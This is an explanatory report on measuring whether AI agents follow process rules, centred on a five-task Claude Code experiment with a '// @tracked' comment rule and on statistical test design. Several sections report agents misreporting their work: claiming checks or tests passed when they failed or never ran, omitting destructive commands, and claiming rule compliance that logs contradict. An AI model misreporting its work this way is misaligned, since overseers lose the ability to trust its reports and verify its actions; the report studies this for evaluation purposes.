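# How the task affects whether AI models follow process rules

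## What a process rule is and how compliance is scored

A process rule is an instruction about how an AI model should do a task, rather than what it should produce. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, describes an auditor who asks an AI agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) to go through fifty files, opening each one individually without scripts or helper agents. The agent agrees, but then makes one batched call covering all fifty files and returns a summary. Even if the summary is good, the agent broke the rule, which was about how to read the files.

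People write process rules when the result alone does not tell them enough. An auditor may have to certify that every file was reviewed separately. A physician who asks for a differential diagnosis, a comparison of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, wants the alternatives considered even when the first guess is right. Software developers put such rules in configuration files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which contain standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of a session. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that the same model follows a process rule on some tasks and not on others.

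As a rough test, an instruction is a process rule if the model could break it and still get the right result. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, make the same distinction between task accuracy and compliance, and point out that a model can have either without the other. "Find the duplicate invoices" is an instruction about the result. A process rule may instead require the model to show a step, such as a "STARTING STEP N" header before each stage of the work, to run a check, such as the full build and test suite before the agent finishes, or to keep to a format. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used a format rule that required every function the agent wrote or changed to begin with the comment "// @tracked". Format rules are the closest to instructions about the result, since the format is visible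 in the product, but code without the comment runs just as well.

Agents break such rules in ordinary work. *AgentLens* (2026) reviews recorded runs of coding agents. In at least 14 of its 32 reviews, the agent broke the required reply format, for example by omitting step headers. In at least 10 of the 32, the agent fell short on verification: it skipped a required analysis, ran a narrower check than instructed, or claimed that all checks had passed when some had failed.

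### A narrower definition

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 596 records of agent runs, most of them synthetic, for testing whether an auditor can find the step at which a run became unsafe. It defines a related term, the procedural constraint, more narrowly. An agent violates this constraint when the user has authorised the action and the system can carry it out, but the agent skips a necessary confirmation, check or precondition, or takes the steps in the wrong order.

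The scheme has other categories for errors that are not procedural. An agent that books a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison of three has acted without authorisation. If the user did ask for a booking, submitting it without confirming the price, date or cancellation terms is a procedural error. An agent that tries to edit a document it can only read has misjudged what the system can do, and one that carries on after a payment tool returns a timeout has lost track of the state of the work. These distinctions matter for scoring because an agent that could not open a file has not broken a rule about how to open files.

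Unlike the everyday idea of a process rule, the definition covers only actions with high stakes or irreversible effects, so a missing code comment would never count. It also doesn't require anyone to have written the process down. In one example, a user asks the agent to transfer 5,000 yuan, and the agent does so without confirming the recipient's account, the amount and the fee. The user never asked for confirmation; that requirement comes from the annotation guidelines. HINTBench doesn't measure how often violations occur, because Wang and colleagues planted the errors in its synthetic records.

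### Where compliance can be read

A scorer can check for compliance in the final text, the reasoning trace or the tool-call log, and the choice can change whether the model passes.

The final text is the model's closing message to the user and, for a coding agent, the code. Scorers can check a format rule directly in this text. McMillan's scoring program parses each changed function and looks at its first line. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, ran checking scripts over 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 software projects. This method works only for rules whose effects show in the files. Opening documents one at a time leaves no trace there, so the only evidence in the final text is any account the agent gives of what it did.

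An agent's own account is least reliable when it reports success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares agents' final reports on building and improving other agents with the actions on record. Nine reports conflicted with the record, all of them claiming completion, while none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure did. In some of the false reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Some agents misreport their work more often than others. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts runs in which an agent claimed passing tests without having run any, didn't mention a destructive command, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing about it. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of eighteen runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the other configurations never did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work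 Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded. These cases help show what false reports look like but are a poor basis for estimating how many there are.

Reading a session's text carefully does not make up for missing logs. Shin showed nine non-expert raters the text of agent sessions without the logs. The majority of raters recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the rule. AI judges were right 40–53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible verdicts. Shin also offers a proof that no reader could judge compliance reliably from the text alone, but it assumes that the part of the agent's behaviour the text does not predict is statistically independent of the text. That is close to assuming the conclusion, so the rating experiment is better evidence.

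The reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. A rule about the reasoning itself, such as a word limit or a required language, can only be scored in the trace. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open models the same rules once for the trace and once for the answer. The models followed them 15.6% of the time in the trace and 57.3% of the time in the answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) cites other 2026 work that found the same contrast. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) required models to begin their reasoning with a set sentence, but Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B put it at the start of the answer instead. A scorer who searched the whole output for that sentence, rather than just the trace, would wrongly pass them.

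A trace is still only text, though, so "I have now checked file 12" is no better evidence in a trace than in the closing message. Many traces are also unavailable. Kwon and colleagues left out Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models because the companies' interfaces did not supply traces in October 2025.

The tool-call log is a record of the agent's actions kept by the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent and gives it tools and instructions. For the auditor's fifty files, the log contains either fifty separate reads or one batched call, which is enough to determine whether the agent followed the rule. Shin uses the log to compute a "compliance gap", which is the share of sessions in which the agent's text claims to follow the rule minus the share in which the log confirms it. In the file-reading experiment behind the auditor's case, one model claimed to follow the rule in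 100% of sessions, and the log confirmed it in 0%.

A log entry for an opened file does not show that the model used the contents, and, as *AgentSWE* notes, an entry marked complete does not show that the action had its intended effect. A short program can count file reads in a log, but judging whether a check was adequate is harder. On HINTBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, but about 36 when it had to locate the faulty step and name the exact type of fault.

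### Compliance rate and base rate

The compliance rate is the share of occasions on which the rule applied and the model kept it:

compliance rate = occasions on which the model kept the rule ÷ occasions on which the rule applied

In *Harness-IF*, a test of twelve models on multi-step coding work, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) mark each rule as passed, failed or not applicable, and leave the rules that are not applicable out of the denominator when calculating the compliance rate. For example, a rule that requires validation whenever a configuration changes does not apply to a run in which no configuration changed, and counting that run as a success would inflate the rate.

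Studies also differ in the unit they score. Shin counts files within a session, McMillan counts functions, and Voria and colleagues count pairs of one instruction and one commit. Suppose an agent writes seventeen functions and forgets the required comment in one. Its compliance rate is 94% by function, but the session fails if every function must comply. The choice of unit therefore affects comparisons between tasks of different lengths. McMillan's tasks ranged from about one function per run to more than seventeen, so a per-session score would make the long tasks look worse even if the agent were equally careful with every function. The number of rules has a similar effect. A model that follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, independently, follows all ten in only about 60% of its responses.

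Compliance rates also depend on the judge. An AI judge contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts in Harness-IF, and when Huang and colleagues swapped the judge on a small sample, the two judges agreed on only 62% of the verdicts. This disagreement affects comparisons between models scored by the same judge less than it affects the absolute rates.

A high compliance rate does not by itself show that the rule had any effect. The rule's effect is the compliance rate minus the base rate, which is how often the model behaves as the rule requires when the rule is absent. In the tests by Purpura and colleagues, nearly every model scored close to 100% on "avoid contradictions" when writing texts such as marketing emails, and presumably most would have done so without being asked. Huang and colleagues reran tasks without the rule and labelled rules as running with, against or neutral to the models' defaults,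 using human curation where the reruns gave no usable label. Overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and every model did worse on rules that went against the defaults, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

Choosing a rule with a known base rate is simpler. No agent in McMillan's study wrote "// @tracked" unprompted in any of 1,669 functions, so the rule caused every such comment in the other runs. Kwon and colleagues set their word limit at a length that a model's ordinary reasoning would fall under 20% of the time, so a score of 20% means the model ignored the limit.

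Base rates can also differ between tasks. Suppose an agent is told to run the tests before finishing, and it complies on 90% of bug fixes and 60% of documentation tasks. If it would have run the tests on 85% of bug fixes and no documentation tasks without the rule, the rule added 5 percentage points on bug fixes and 60 on documentation, even though compliance was lower on documentation. The compliance rate is enough for someone who only needs the tests to run, but judging whether the rule was worth writing also requires the base rate.

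### What the claim says

At least four things could affect compliance: the task, the rule's requirement, its wording and its placement. A study can easily change several at once. In the auditor's case, the task is the work on the fifty files, such as summarizing them or searching for errors. The requirement is to read each file individually; giving a written reason for each decision would be a different requirement. The wording is how the requirement is phrased. For example, "open each file individually" and "never read files in batches" mean much the same thing. The placement is where the model receives the rule, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message or a configuration file. If a study pairs each task with its own rule, comparing the results cannot by itself show whether the task or the requirement made the difference.

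This report examines a weak and a strong claim about how the task affects compliance. The weak claim is that compliance differs between tasks when the rule, its wording, its placement and the model stay the same. The size of that difference is the task variance. The strong claim is that compliance differs more between tasks than between wordings of the same rule. The strong claim matters more in practice because it implies that rewording a rule will often affect compliance less than the choice of task does.

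Testing the weak form requires giving a model the same rule, with the same wording and placement, on at least two tasks, with enough repeated runs to rule out chance. Testing the strong form requires a study that varies both tasks and wordings and measures their effects in the same unit. The result would still depend on which tasks and wordings were chosen. Wording would look dominant if five near-identical tasks were combined with wordings that ranged from a polite aside to a threat, and the task would look dominant if varied tasks were combined with five light paraphrases. McMillan's experiment kept one wording across five tasks and varied the rule's placement and the length of the file around it. It can therefore test the weak form and compare the effects of task and placement, but it can't show whether the task matters more than the wording.

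## How to test whether the task or the rule makes the difference

To separate the effect of the task from the effect of the wording, a tester has to run every wording on every task, several times each, which statisticians call a crossed design. The tester can then compare different tasks under the same wording and different wordings on the same task. McMillan's study is only a partial example because it used a single wording.

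### Choosing the rule and the tasks

The first step is to choose a rule that a program can check. AI judges make mistakes, and if they make more on some tasks than on others, the errors will look like a task effect. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models follow constraints in long conversations, measured these mistakes by having models write answers that deliberately kept or broke a constraint. Its chosen judge, GPT-oss-120B, wrongly failed 11.5% of the answers that kept the constraint and wrongly passed 0.7% of those that broke it. If a judge made errors at these rates on every task, it would shrink a true gap of 20 percentage points between two tasks to about 17.5.

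The rule must also apply to every task, and it must be possible to follow it there. An agent can't run the tests in a project that has none. Canaverde and colleagues screened their constraints for this problem. They paired each constraint with 100 randomly chosen tasks and put four questions about each pair to three AI judges:

- Does the constraint really limit how the model should answer?
- Does it concern a different topic from the task?
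- Does it suit the type of output the task requires?
- Does it belong to one of four categories (language, style, format or numbers)?

A constraint passed on a task if the answer to the second question was no and the other answers were yes. It stayed in the benchmark only if every judge passed it on at least 70% of the tasks. For example, "Answer in at most 100 words" suits almost any task, while requiring a Python function definition only makes sense for programming.

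A comparison between tasks needs a rule that can be followed on every task, so the 70% threshold is too loose. It would allow a rule that is impossible to follow on three tasks out of ten. The four questions also don't establish whether a model can produce a compliant answer. When Canaverde and colleagues combined constraints in threes, they therefore also generated answers and checked whether at least one satisfied all three. With 20 tasks, a tester can write one compliant solution per task by hand and run the checking program on it, which also tests the program.

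The next step is to measure the base rate, which is how often models follow the rule when the prompt doesn't include it. Canaverde and colleagues removed constraints that models tend to satisfy anyway, such as "Answer in proper English". They collected answers to 100 tasks with no constraint in the prompt, and kept a constraint only if every judge found that at least 70% of the answers broke it. A constraint could still pass this test if models satisfied it by default on three tasks in ten and never on the rest, so the tester should measure the base rate on each task separately.

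### Crossing tasks with wordings

Each combination of one task, one wording and one model is a cell. For example, 20 tasks, 10 wordings and 2 models make 400 cells. Running each cell three times takes 1,200 sessions, and running each task five times per model without the rule adds another 200. The harness and the rule's placement should stay the same throughout.

All the wordings must require the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what must stay constant when testers vary a prompt: the task, any inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. Adding "and note its length" to "open each file individually" would make a different rule, because it adds a step.

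Every wording also has to appear with every task, so that someone choosing a wording can see whether it does better than another across tasks. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variation in correct answers between the question, the change made to the prompt and the run, but it treats the changes as specific to each question. It can therefore measure how much rewording matters overall, but can't compare particular wordings across tasks.

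Each cell needs several runs because the same model can behave differently each time it gets the same input. With one run per cell, the tester can't tell a wording that fails on a particular task from a single unlucky run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for this reason, noting that a single-run design can't measure how much results vary between runs. Three runs per cell are useful when the analysis combines many cells, but they reveal little about any one cell. Even with ten runs, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way if the true compliance rate is 80%.

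### Choosing the scoring unit

Two tasks can get different compliance scores just because of the unit of scoring. Suppose an agent adds a required comment to 95% of the functions it writes, whatever the task. If a task needs one function per session, the agent follows the rule in 95% of sessions. If a task needs 16 functions, it follows the rule for every function in only 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, of sessions. The two tasks therefore differ by 51 percentage points when scored by session.

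Scoring by function removes this gap. The 44% figure holds only if omissions are independent. If they cluster in a few sessions, more of the long sessions will have none. For an auditor who needs every file opened, the session is still the right unit to score, and the longer task is riskier. But the extra risk comes from the number of chances to fail, so a tester should not attribute it to the kind of work.

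Even when compared function by function, long and short tasks are not fully comparable, because compliance can decline as a session goes on. When Canaverde and colleagues gave models a single constraint at the start of a 50-turn conversation, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. A long task's average includes many late functions that a short task doesn't have, so it may be lower for that reason alone. The tester can check for this by comparing only the first function of each session.

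### Fitting a model with a term for the task

Compliance rates would differ a little between tasks even if the task had no effect, because runs vary by chance. A mixed-effects logistic model estimates how much the tasks differ beyond that. It adds up the contributions of the wording, the model, the task and the individual run:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = baseline + wording + model + task + run

Here p is the probability that the agent follows the rule on one occasion, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of compliance. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 73% to 1, 88% to 2 and 95% to about 3. Using log-odds keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 100%.

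The statistical model is called "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. Wording and AI model are fixed effects, so the tester estimates a separate number for each wording and each AI model. Task and run are random effects. The tester treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies, which is the task variance. The run term does the same for sessions. Functions written in one session tend to resemble each other. For example, an agent that missed the rule at the start may omit the comment throughout. Without a run term, the analysis would treat 16 functions from one session as 16 independent pieces of evidence. If each session gives only one verdict, the tester leaves this term out.

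The share of the variance due to the task is then:

share = task variance ÷ (task variance + run variance + 3.29)

The 3.29 represents the chance variation that remains between one occasion and the next. Yes-or-no outcomes have no variance of their own on the log-odds scale, so statisticians assume a hidden score behind each outcome, and the agent keeps the rule when the score passes a threshold. In a logistic model, the random part of that score follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29 (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017, *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*). Epidemiologists use the same formula. *General contextual effects on neglected tropical disease risk in rural Kenya* applies it to infections, with a person's propensity to become infected as the hidden score and variances for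 households and two sizes of district in place of tasks and runs.

For example, a task variance of 1.0 and a run variance of 0.7 give a share of 1.0 ÷ 4.99, or 20%, which corresponds to large differences between tasks. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* (Adam, Twabi and Manda, 2021) describes how to convert the variance into a typical gap, called the median odds ratio. For two tasks picked at random, this is the median of the higher odds of compliance divided by the lower. A variance of 1.0 gives a ratio of about 2.6. If the agent complies 50% of the time on the task with the lower odds, it typically complies about 72% of the time on the other.

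The share also depends on the scale. Shares calculated with 3.29 tend to be higher than shares of the variation in the yes-or-no outcomes. To approximate shares of the variation in outcomes, Nakagawa and colleagues replace 3.29 with 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)), which is 4 when average compliance is 50% and about 11 when it is 90%. The 20% in the example would become about 18% at 50% compliance and about 8% at 90%. The tester should therefore report the compliance rate on each task alongside the share.

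To test the strong claim, that compliance differs more between tasks than between wordings, the tester can treat wording as a random effect too and compare the two variances. The model also needs a term for combinations of task and wording, since a wording may help on some tasks and not on others. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) leaves such combinations out of its main model and cautions that the leftover variance is therefore not pure noise between repeats. If the compliance model left them out, much of that variation would end up in the run variance. The variances for wording and for the combinations both belong in the denominator of the share.

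The logistic model can fail when the outcomes are too uniform. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models editing code, used a linear model of the probability instead because the runs were all correct or all incorrect in 81.9% of its combinations of task and condition. A rule that an agent always keeps on some tasks and never on others would cause the same problem. The linear model gives differences in percentage points, which are easier to read, but the formula with 3.29 does not apply to it.

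### Deciding how many tasks to use

Sessions on the same task resemble each other, so 100 sessions on one task reveal less about tasks in general than one session on each of 100 tasks. Education researchers face the same problem when they assign whole classes, rather than individual students, to a teaching method. They correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × share

For a compliance test, m is the number of sessions per task. Dividing the total number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions they are worth. As an illustration, take 100 sessions on each of 5 tasks and a share of 0.08. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.08 = 8.92, so the 500 sessions are worth about 56 independent ones. Spreading the same 500 sessions over more tasks makes them worth far more:

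| Tasks | Sessions per task | Design effect | Equivalent independent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 8.92 | 56 |
| 10 | 50 | 4.92 | 102 |
| 20 | 25 | 2.92 | 171 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.72 | 291 |

Adding sessions to the same five tasks hardly helps. At this share, no number of them could give more information than 62 independent sessions.

A share of 0.08 is plausible but may be optimistic. McMillan reported a task variance of 0.310 and no run variance, which puts the share at 0.086 or less. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a usual range of 0 to 0.20. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tested language models in English and Indic languages, estimated a correlation of 0.31 between responses to the same harmless prompt and 0.45 for harmful prompts. At 0.31, the 500 sessions would give only about as much information as 16 independent ones. The design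 effect should be calculated from the correlation between yes-or-no outcomes, as in that study, so a share calculated with 3.29 will somewhat overstate the loss of information.

This loss affects estimates of average compliance across tasks in general. It matters less for comparing wordings in a crossed design, because the design tests every wording on the same tasks and an easy task raises compliance for all of them. The loss affects that comparison only to the extent that the effect of the wording varies from task to task.

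### Ways the test can mislead

**Too few tasks.** Estimating the variance between tasks takes more tasks than showing that two particular tasks differ. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random*, simulated plant heights on two to eight mountains. With few mountains, the estimated variance between them was often zero when the true variance was not, so an estimate of zero from a few tasks is weak evidence that the task makes no difference. They advise using at least eight groups, mainly for estimating an average effect. Adam and colleagues found that estimates of the share were generally unbiased from 10 groups of 20 observations, but they recommend 300 groups of at least 50 for negligible bias.

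An unbiased estimate can still be very uncertain. Even if a tester knew the exact log-odds of compliance on each of five tasks from unlimited runs, the 95% confidence interval for the task variance would run from about a third of the estimate to eight times it, assuming that task effects follow a normal distribution. With 20 tasks, it would run from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate. A tester with only five tasks can treat them as fixed effects and report how those five differ. This can support the weak claim, that compliance differs between tasks, but it does not show how much compliance varies across tasks in general.

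The same rule can demand more on one task than on another. "Run the full test suite before finishing" may take ten seconds in one project and forty minutes in another, and "show every step" requires more work on a thirty-step problem than on a two-step one. These differences are part of the task effect if the question is on which tasks the agent will follow the rule, but they are a confounder if the question is whether the kind of work itself makes the agent less likely to comply. Recording the time or number of actions that compliance takes on each task helps separate the effect of the rule's demands from the effect of the kind of work.

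A test that compares polite rules with strict ones needs several sentences in each style. With only one of each, if models follow the strict sentence more often, the cause could be its strictness, its length or a single clear verb. For the same reason, a claim about kinds of task needs several tasks of each kind.

A change can raise compliance in one model and lower it in another, so that the average across models shows no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* found that language had opposite effects in different models, so it reported results for each model separately. Tests of tasks and wordings need the same precaution.

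An agent sometimes asks a question or gives up instead of producing work, which leaves nothing to score. McMillan's compliance rate for Claude Opus 4.7 excludes 38 of 150 sessions for this reason, 36 of them on two tasks. Excluding these sessions can reverse a comparison between tasks. Suppose an agent produces output in all 20 sessions on task A and complies in 14, which is 70%. On task B it produces output in only 10 of 20 sessions and complies in 9. Task B's rate is 90% if the tester excludes the empty sessions, 45% if they count as failures, and 95% if they count as compliant. The tester should report the share of sessions that produced output on each task, and check whether the comparison holds both when all empty sessions count as failures and when they all count as compliant.

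## One rule tested on five coding tasks

McMillan's May 2026 study covers 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In nearly all of them, the agent read the "// @tracked" rule in a configuration file and then did one of five coding tasks. It wrote or changed 16,050 functions in total, and a program checked each one for the comment.

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one project, a template for building websites in TypeScript. McMillan prepared 23 versions of the configuration files, all of which used the same wording for the rule that a function "MUST begin with the comment // @tracked". The versions differed in length, where the rule appeared, how many files there were, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. The agent did each task ten times with each version, for a total of 230 sessions per task. In each session, the agent worked through a single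 request with no further input.

### The task compared with the file

The agent followed the rule in about 63% of functions overall. The table shows how far that rate moved with each thing McMillan varied.

| What varied | Range covered | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% | 67.7% | 7.7 |
| Position of the rule | line 2 to line 250 | 61.8% | 67.7% | 5.9 |
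| Number of files | one, two or four | 61.7% | 68.2% | 6.5 |
| Contradicting instruction | absent or present | 63.7% | 64.1% | under 0.5 |
| Task | five tasks | 45.1% | 84.4% | 39.3 |

The spread between tasks is about five times the largest spread from any feature of the files. Chance can't explain it, because adding the task to a statistical model that already included each function's place in the session improved the fit (p ≈ 10⁻⁷⁵). This is good evidence that the task affects compliance. The five-to-one ratio is less certain because it depends on which tasks and files McMillan chose to test. Some projects have configuration files of 5,000 lines, ten times McMillan's longest, and five other tasks might have been more alike.

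| Task | Kind of work | Functions per session | Functions in total | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-check endpoint | new code, simple | 1.0 | 230 | 82.6% |
| Button component | new code, fairly simple | 1.2 | 269 | 84.4% |
| Sign-in system | new system, medium | 16.0 | 3,671 | 72.7% |
| Sidebar refactor | change to existing code, fairly complex | 17.5 | 4,028 | 45.1% |
| Analytics dashboard | new code, complex | 15.0 | 3,439 | 71.3% |

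On the two tasks with the highest compliance rates, the agent wrote only about one function per session, so compliance had little time to decline. It is fairer to compare the sidebar refactor, in which the agent reorganised an existing part of the page, with the analytics dashboard, which it built from scratch, because both took many functions. Compliance was 26.2 points lower on the sidebar than on the dashboard.

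Much of the task effect comes from the sidebar alone. The other tasks span 13.1 points, and the two long ones, the sign-in system and the dashboard, differ by only 1.4. The 13.1-point range is still larger than the effect of any feature of the files produced, but part of it may reflect session length rather than the kind of work.

These rates count functions, and the results are much worse for someone who needs the comment on every function. The agent missed at least one function in 756 of the 1,150 sessions. Only 82 functions in the two short tasks lacked the comment, so at least 674 of those 756 sessions were among the 690 sessions on the three long tasks. The agent therefore complied fully in at most 16 long sessions, or about 2%.

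### Which null results are evidence of no effect

None of the four file features had a statistically detectable effect, and neither did the three combinations of features that McMillan tested. The p-values were 0.16 for length, 0.83 for position, 0.19 for the number of files and 0.76 for the contradiction. A high p-value means that chance alone could easily produce differences of the observed size. It does not show whether the feature makes no difference or the experiment was too small to detect one.

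A Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from uninformative data. *Replication of null results* explains that it compares how probable the data are if there is no effect with how probable they are if there is one. A value near 1 means the data are uninformative. In McMillan's analysis, the data were about 10 times more probable if file length made no difference than if it did, and about 19 times more probable if the contradicting instruction made none. These two results are evidence that the effects are absent or very small. McMillan has no such evidence for position or the number of files, where the experiment only failed to find a difference.

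The Bayes factors of 10 and 19 depend on how large an effect the analyst expected. If the analyst expects only small effects, finding almost nothing is less surprising, so it is weaker evidence for no effect. McMillan repeated the calculation with narrower and wider expectations. With the narrowest, both Bayes factors fell to about 5, which statisticians usually call moderate evidence. With the widest, both rose above 40.

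The length result is also limited because McMillan tested for a steady trend, in which compliance keeps rising or falling as the file grows. Observed compliance was 60.0% at 25 lines, 65.2% at 100, 67.7% at 250 and 64.0% at 500. A rise followed by a fall partly cancels out when fitted with a straight line, so the Bayes factor is weaker evidence against a peak at a middle length than against a steady trend.

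McMillan writes that the design rules out effects of position or number of files larger than about 6 percentage points, which seems too strong. The largest observed differences were about 6 points (5.9 between the top and bottom of the file, and 6.0 between one file and four). With a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, the true differences could be anything from zero to about 12 points. Moving the rule to the top of the file could therefore help more than McMillan suggests, though still much less than the 26-point difference between the sidebar and the dashboard. There was also no sign that compliance dips when the rule is in the middle of the file. Researchers have found that models use the middle of a text less than its ends, but mainly in texts much longer than a 250-line file.

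These findings don't fit well with the advice in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, which is to keep each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. Anthropic also warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. In McMillan's experiment, the shortest file had the lowest compliance rate, and a contradiction in a second file made no visible difference. If the agent had been choosing at random between the two instructions, compliance should have dropped. But the contradicting instruction opposed the rule in meaning without repeating its words, and McMillan notes that a more conspicuous contradiction might have had an effect. The advice on length may also hold for files far longer than 500 lines.

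### A small share of the variance and a large gap between tasks

McMillan's statistical model gives a task variance of 0.310 on the log-odds scale. Putting that into the variance-share formula gives:

0.310 ÷ (0.310 + 3.29) = 0.086, or 8.6%

For that estimate, the share is at most 8.6%, because any variance between sessions would make the denominator larger. With a share this small, the task seems at first to matter little.

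Converting the same number into compliance rates gives a different impression. The standard deviation between tasks is the square root of 0.310, or about 0.557. Suppose compliance on a typical task is 70%:

- 70% corresponds to log-odds of 0.847.
- One standard deviation lower is 0.847 − 0.557 = 0.290, or about 57%.
- One standard deviation higher is 0.847 + 0.557 = 1.404, or about 80%.

If task effects are normally distributed, about a third of tasks would fall outside even this range of 57% to 80%. The median odds ratio that Adam and colleagues describe is about 1.7, so two tasks picked at random would typically differ by as much as 60% differs from 72%.

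Both results are correct because they measure different things. The share measures how well the task predicts whether a single function has the comment. Suppose half of all functions come from a task with 57% compliance and half from a task with 80%. Knowing which task a function came from doesn't settle whether it has the comment, since both outcomes are common on both tasks. In this example, the task accounts for only about 6% of the variance in whether functions have the comment, and the rest is chance variation between functions.

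Over many functions, that chance variation mostly averages out, but the difference between the tasks remains. In 1,000 functions from each task, the agent would leave out the comment about 430 times on one and 200 times on the other. That difference is useful to a reviewer deciding where to look for omissions. The 8.6% still means that knowing the task doesn't help much in predicting whether one particular function will comply.

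The figure of 0.310 is very uncertain because it comes from only five tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 2.6. At the low end, the range around a 70% task would be 63% to 77%, and the ceiling on the share would be about 3%. At the high end, the range would be 32% to 92%, and the ceiling about 44%. Converting the five compliance rates in the table to log-odds also suggests a larger variance, about 0.56. The model's estimate may be lower because another variable, such as the number of functions in the session, accounts for part of the gap between short and long tasks.

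Oberpriller and colleagues list rules of thumb for how many groups such an estimate needs: five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. Five tasks only just meets the most lenient of these. Having so few tasks is less of a problem for the null results for the files. In simulations by Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, having few groups did little harm to the estimates of other effects.

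### Compliance falls as the session goes on

Within a session, the odds that the agent added the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote (odds ratio 0.944, 95% confidence interval 0.937 to 0.951). At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance would fall to about 63% by its sixteenth function. McMillan noticed this pattern while examining the data, without having planned to test for it, and therefore asks for an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

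McMillan calls this decline the largest effect in the study, which is hard to reconcile with the gaps between tasks. The decline is measured per function and the task effect per task, so comparing them requires choosing a session length. Over sixteen functions, the average decline multiplies the odds of compliance by 0.42. In McMillan's model, going from the health-check endpoint to the sidebar refactor multiplies them by 0.243. The average decline would take about 25 functions to lower the odds that much.

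The average also hides large differences between tasks. On the dashboard the odds fell by 17% per function and on the sidebar by 4.5%, while the sign-in system had no overall trend. The differences are clearest in component files, which define pieces of the interface such as menus and charts. This table gives the compliance rate in those files at three stages of the session:

| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
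|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in system | 90% | 55% | 84% |
| Sidebar refactor | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Analytics dashboard | 98% | 66% | 14% |

The sidebar task was already 32 points behind the dashboard task in the first three functions, so its low overall rate is not just a result of long sessions. Late in the session, the dashboard's rate had fallen further and was lower than the sidebar's. The overall gap of 26.2 points is an average over sessions of this length, and a shorter or longer version of the same work could have produced a different gap.

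Compliance also depended on the kind of file, staying high throughout the session in files that define whole pages and layouts. Overall compliance rose slightly towards the end of long sessions, but McMillan attributes this mainly to the agent writing more of these files by then, not to renewed attention to the rule.

In sessions where the agent omitted the comment at least once, it typically first did so at the fourth function. It still added the comment to 55% of later functions. McMillan considers two explanations: the agent may fail to take in the rule at the start, or take it in and gradually lose track of it. These would call for different remedies, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. A stated intention to comply only modestly predicted compliance. The agent explicitly mentioned the rule in about 10% of sessions, and compliance was 72.0% in those sessions, compared with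 62.8% in the others.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a similar decline outside coding, in a conversational agent whose prompt limited replies to two sentences. Early in a session 82% of replies kept to the limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did. People who kept talking that long may have had different conversations from those who stopped early, which could explain some of the drop. McMillan's sessions avoid this problem because the agent received the same five tasks each time.

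### A second project and two other models

McMillan repeated part of the experiment on Umami, a web analytics program with 663 files. With the same configuration, Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in 56.7% of functions, 11.0 points lower than on the template. The five tasks ranked in the same order for compliance, but because they were the same tasks, this is not evidence about other kinds of work. Adding a second file with a contradictory instruction changed compliance by 0.6 points.

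Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, followed the rule less often than Sonnet 4.6 on the original template project (54.9% against 67.7%). The choice of project and model each changed compliance by more than any observed difference between file layouts. With only two projects and two comparable models, McMillan can't say which of their features mattered. Compliance declined within sessions in all three combinations of model and project. The odds ratios per function were 0.960 for Sonnet on the template, 0.971 for Opus on the template and 0.934 for Sonnet on Umami. McMillan found no detectable difference between these ratios, but the samples were too small to show that they are the same.

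A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in 82.0% of the sessions where it produced code. This rate is hard to compare with the others because Opus 4.7 ran on a newer version of Claude Code that also turned on adaptive thinking, a setting that lets the model decide how much to reason first. The rate also excludes sessions where the model produced no code and instead asked a clarifying question that nobody was there to answer. Nearly all of these were on the sign-in system and the sidebar refactor, so excluding them probably raises the rate.

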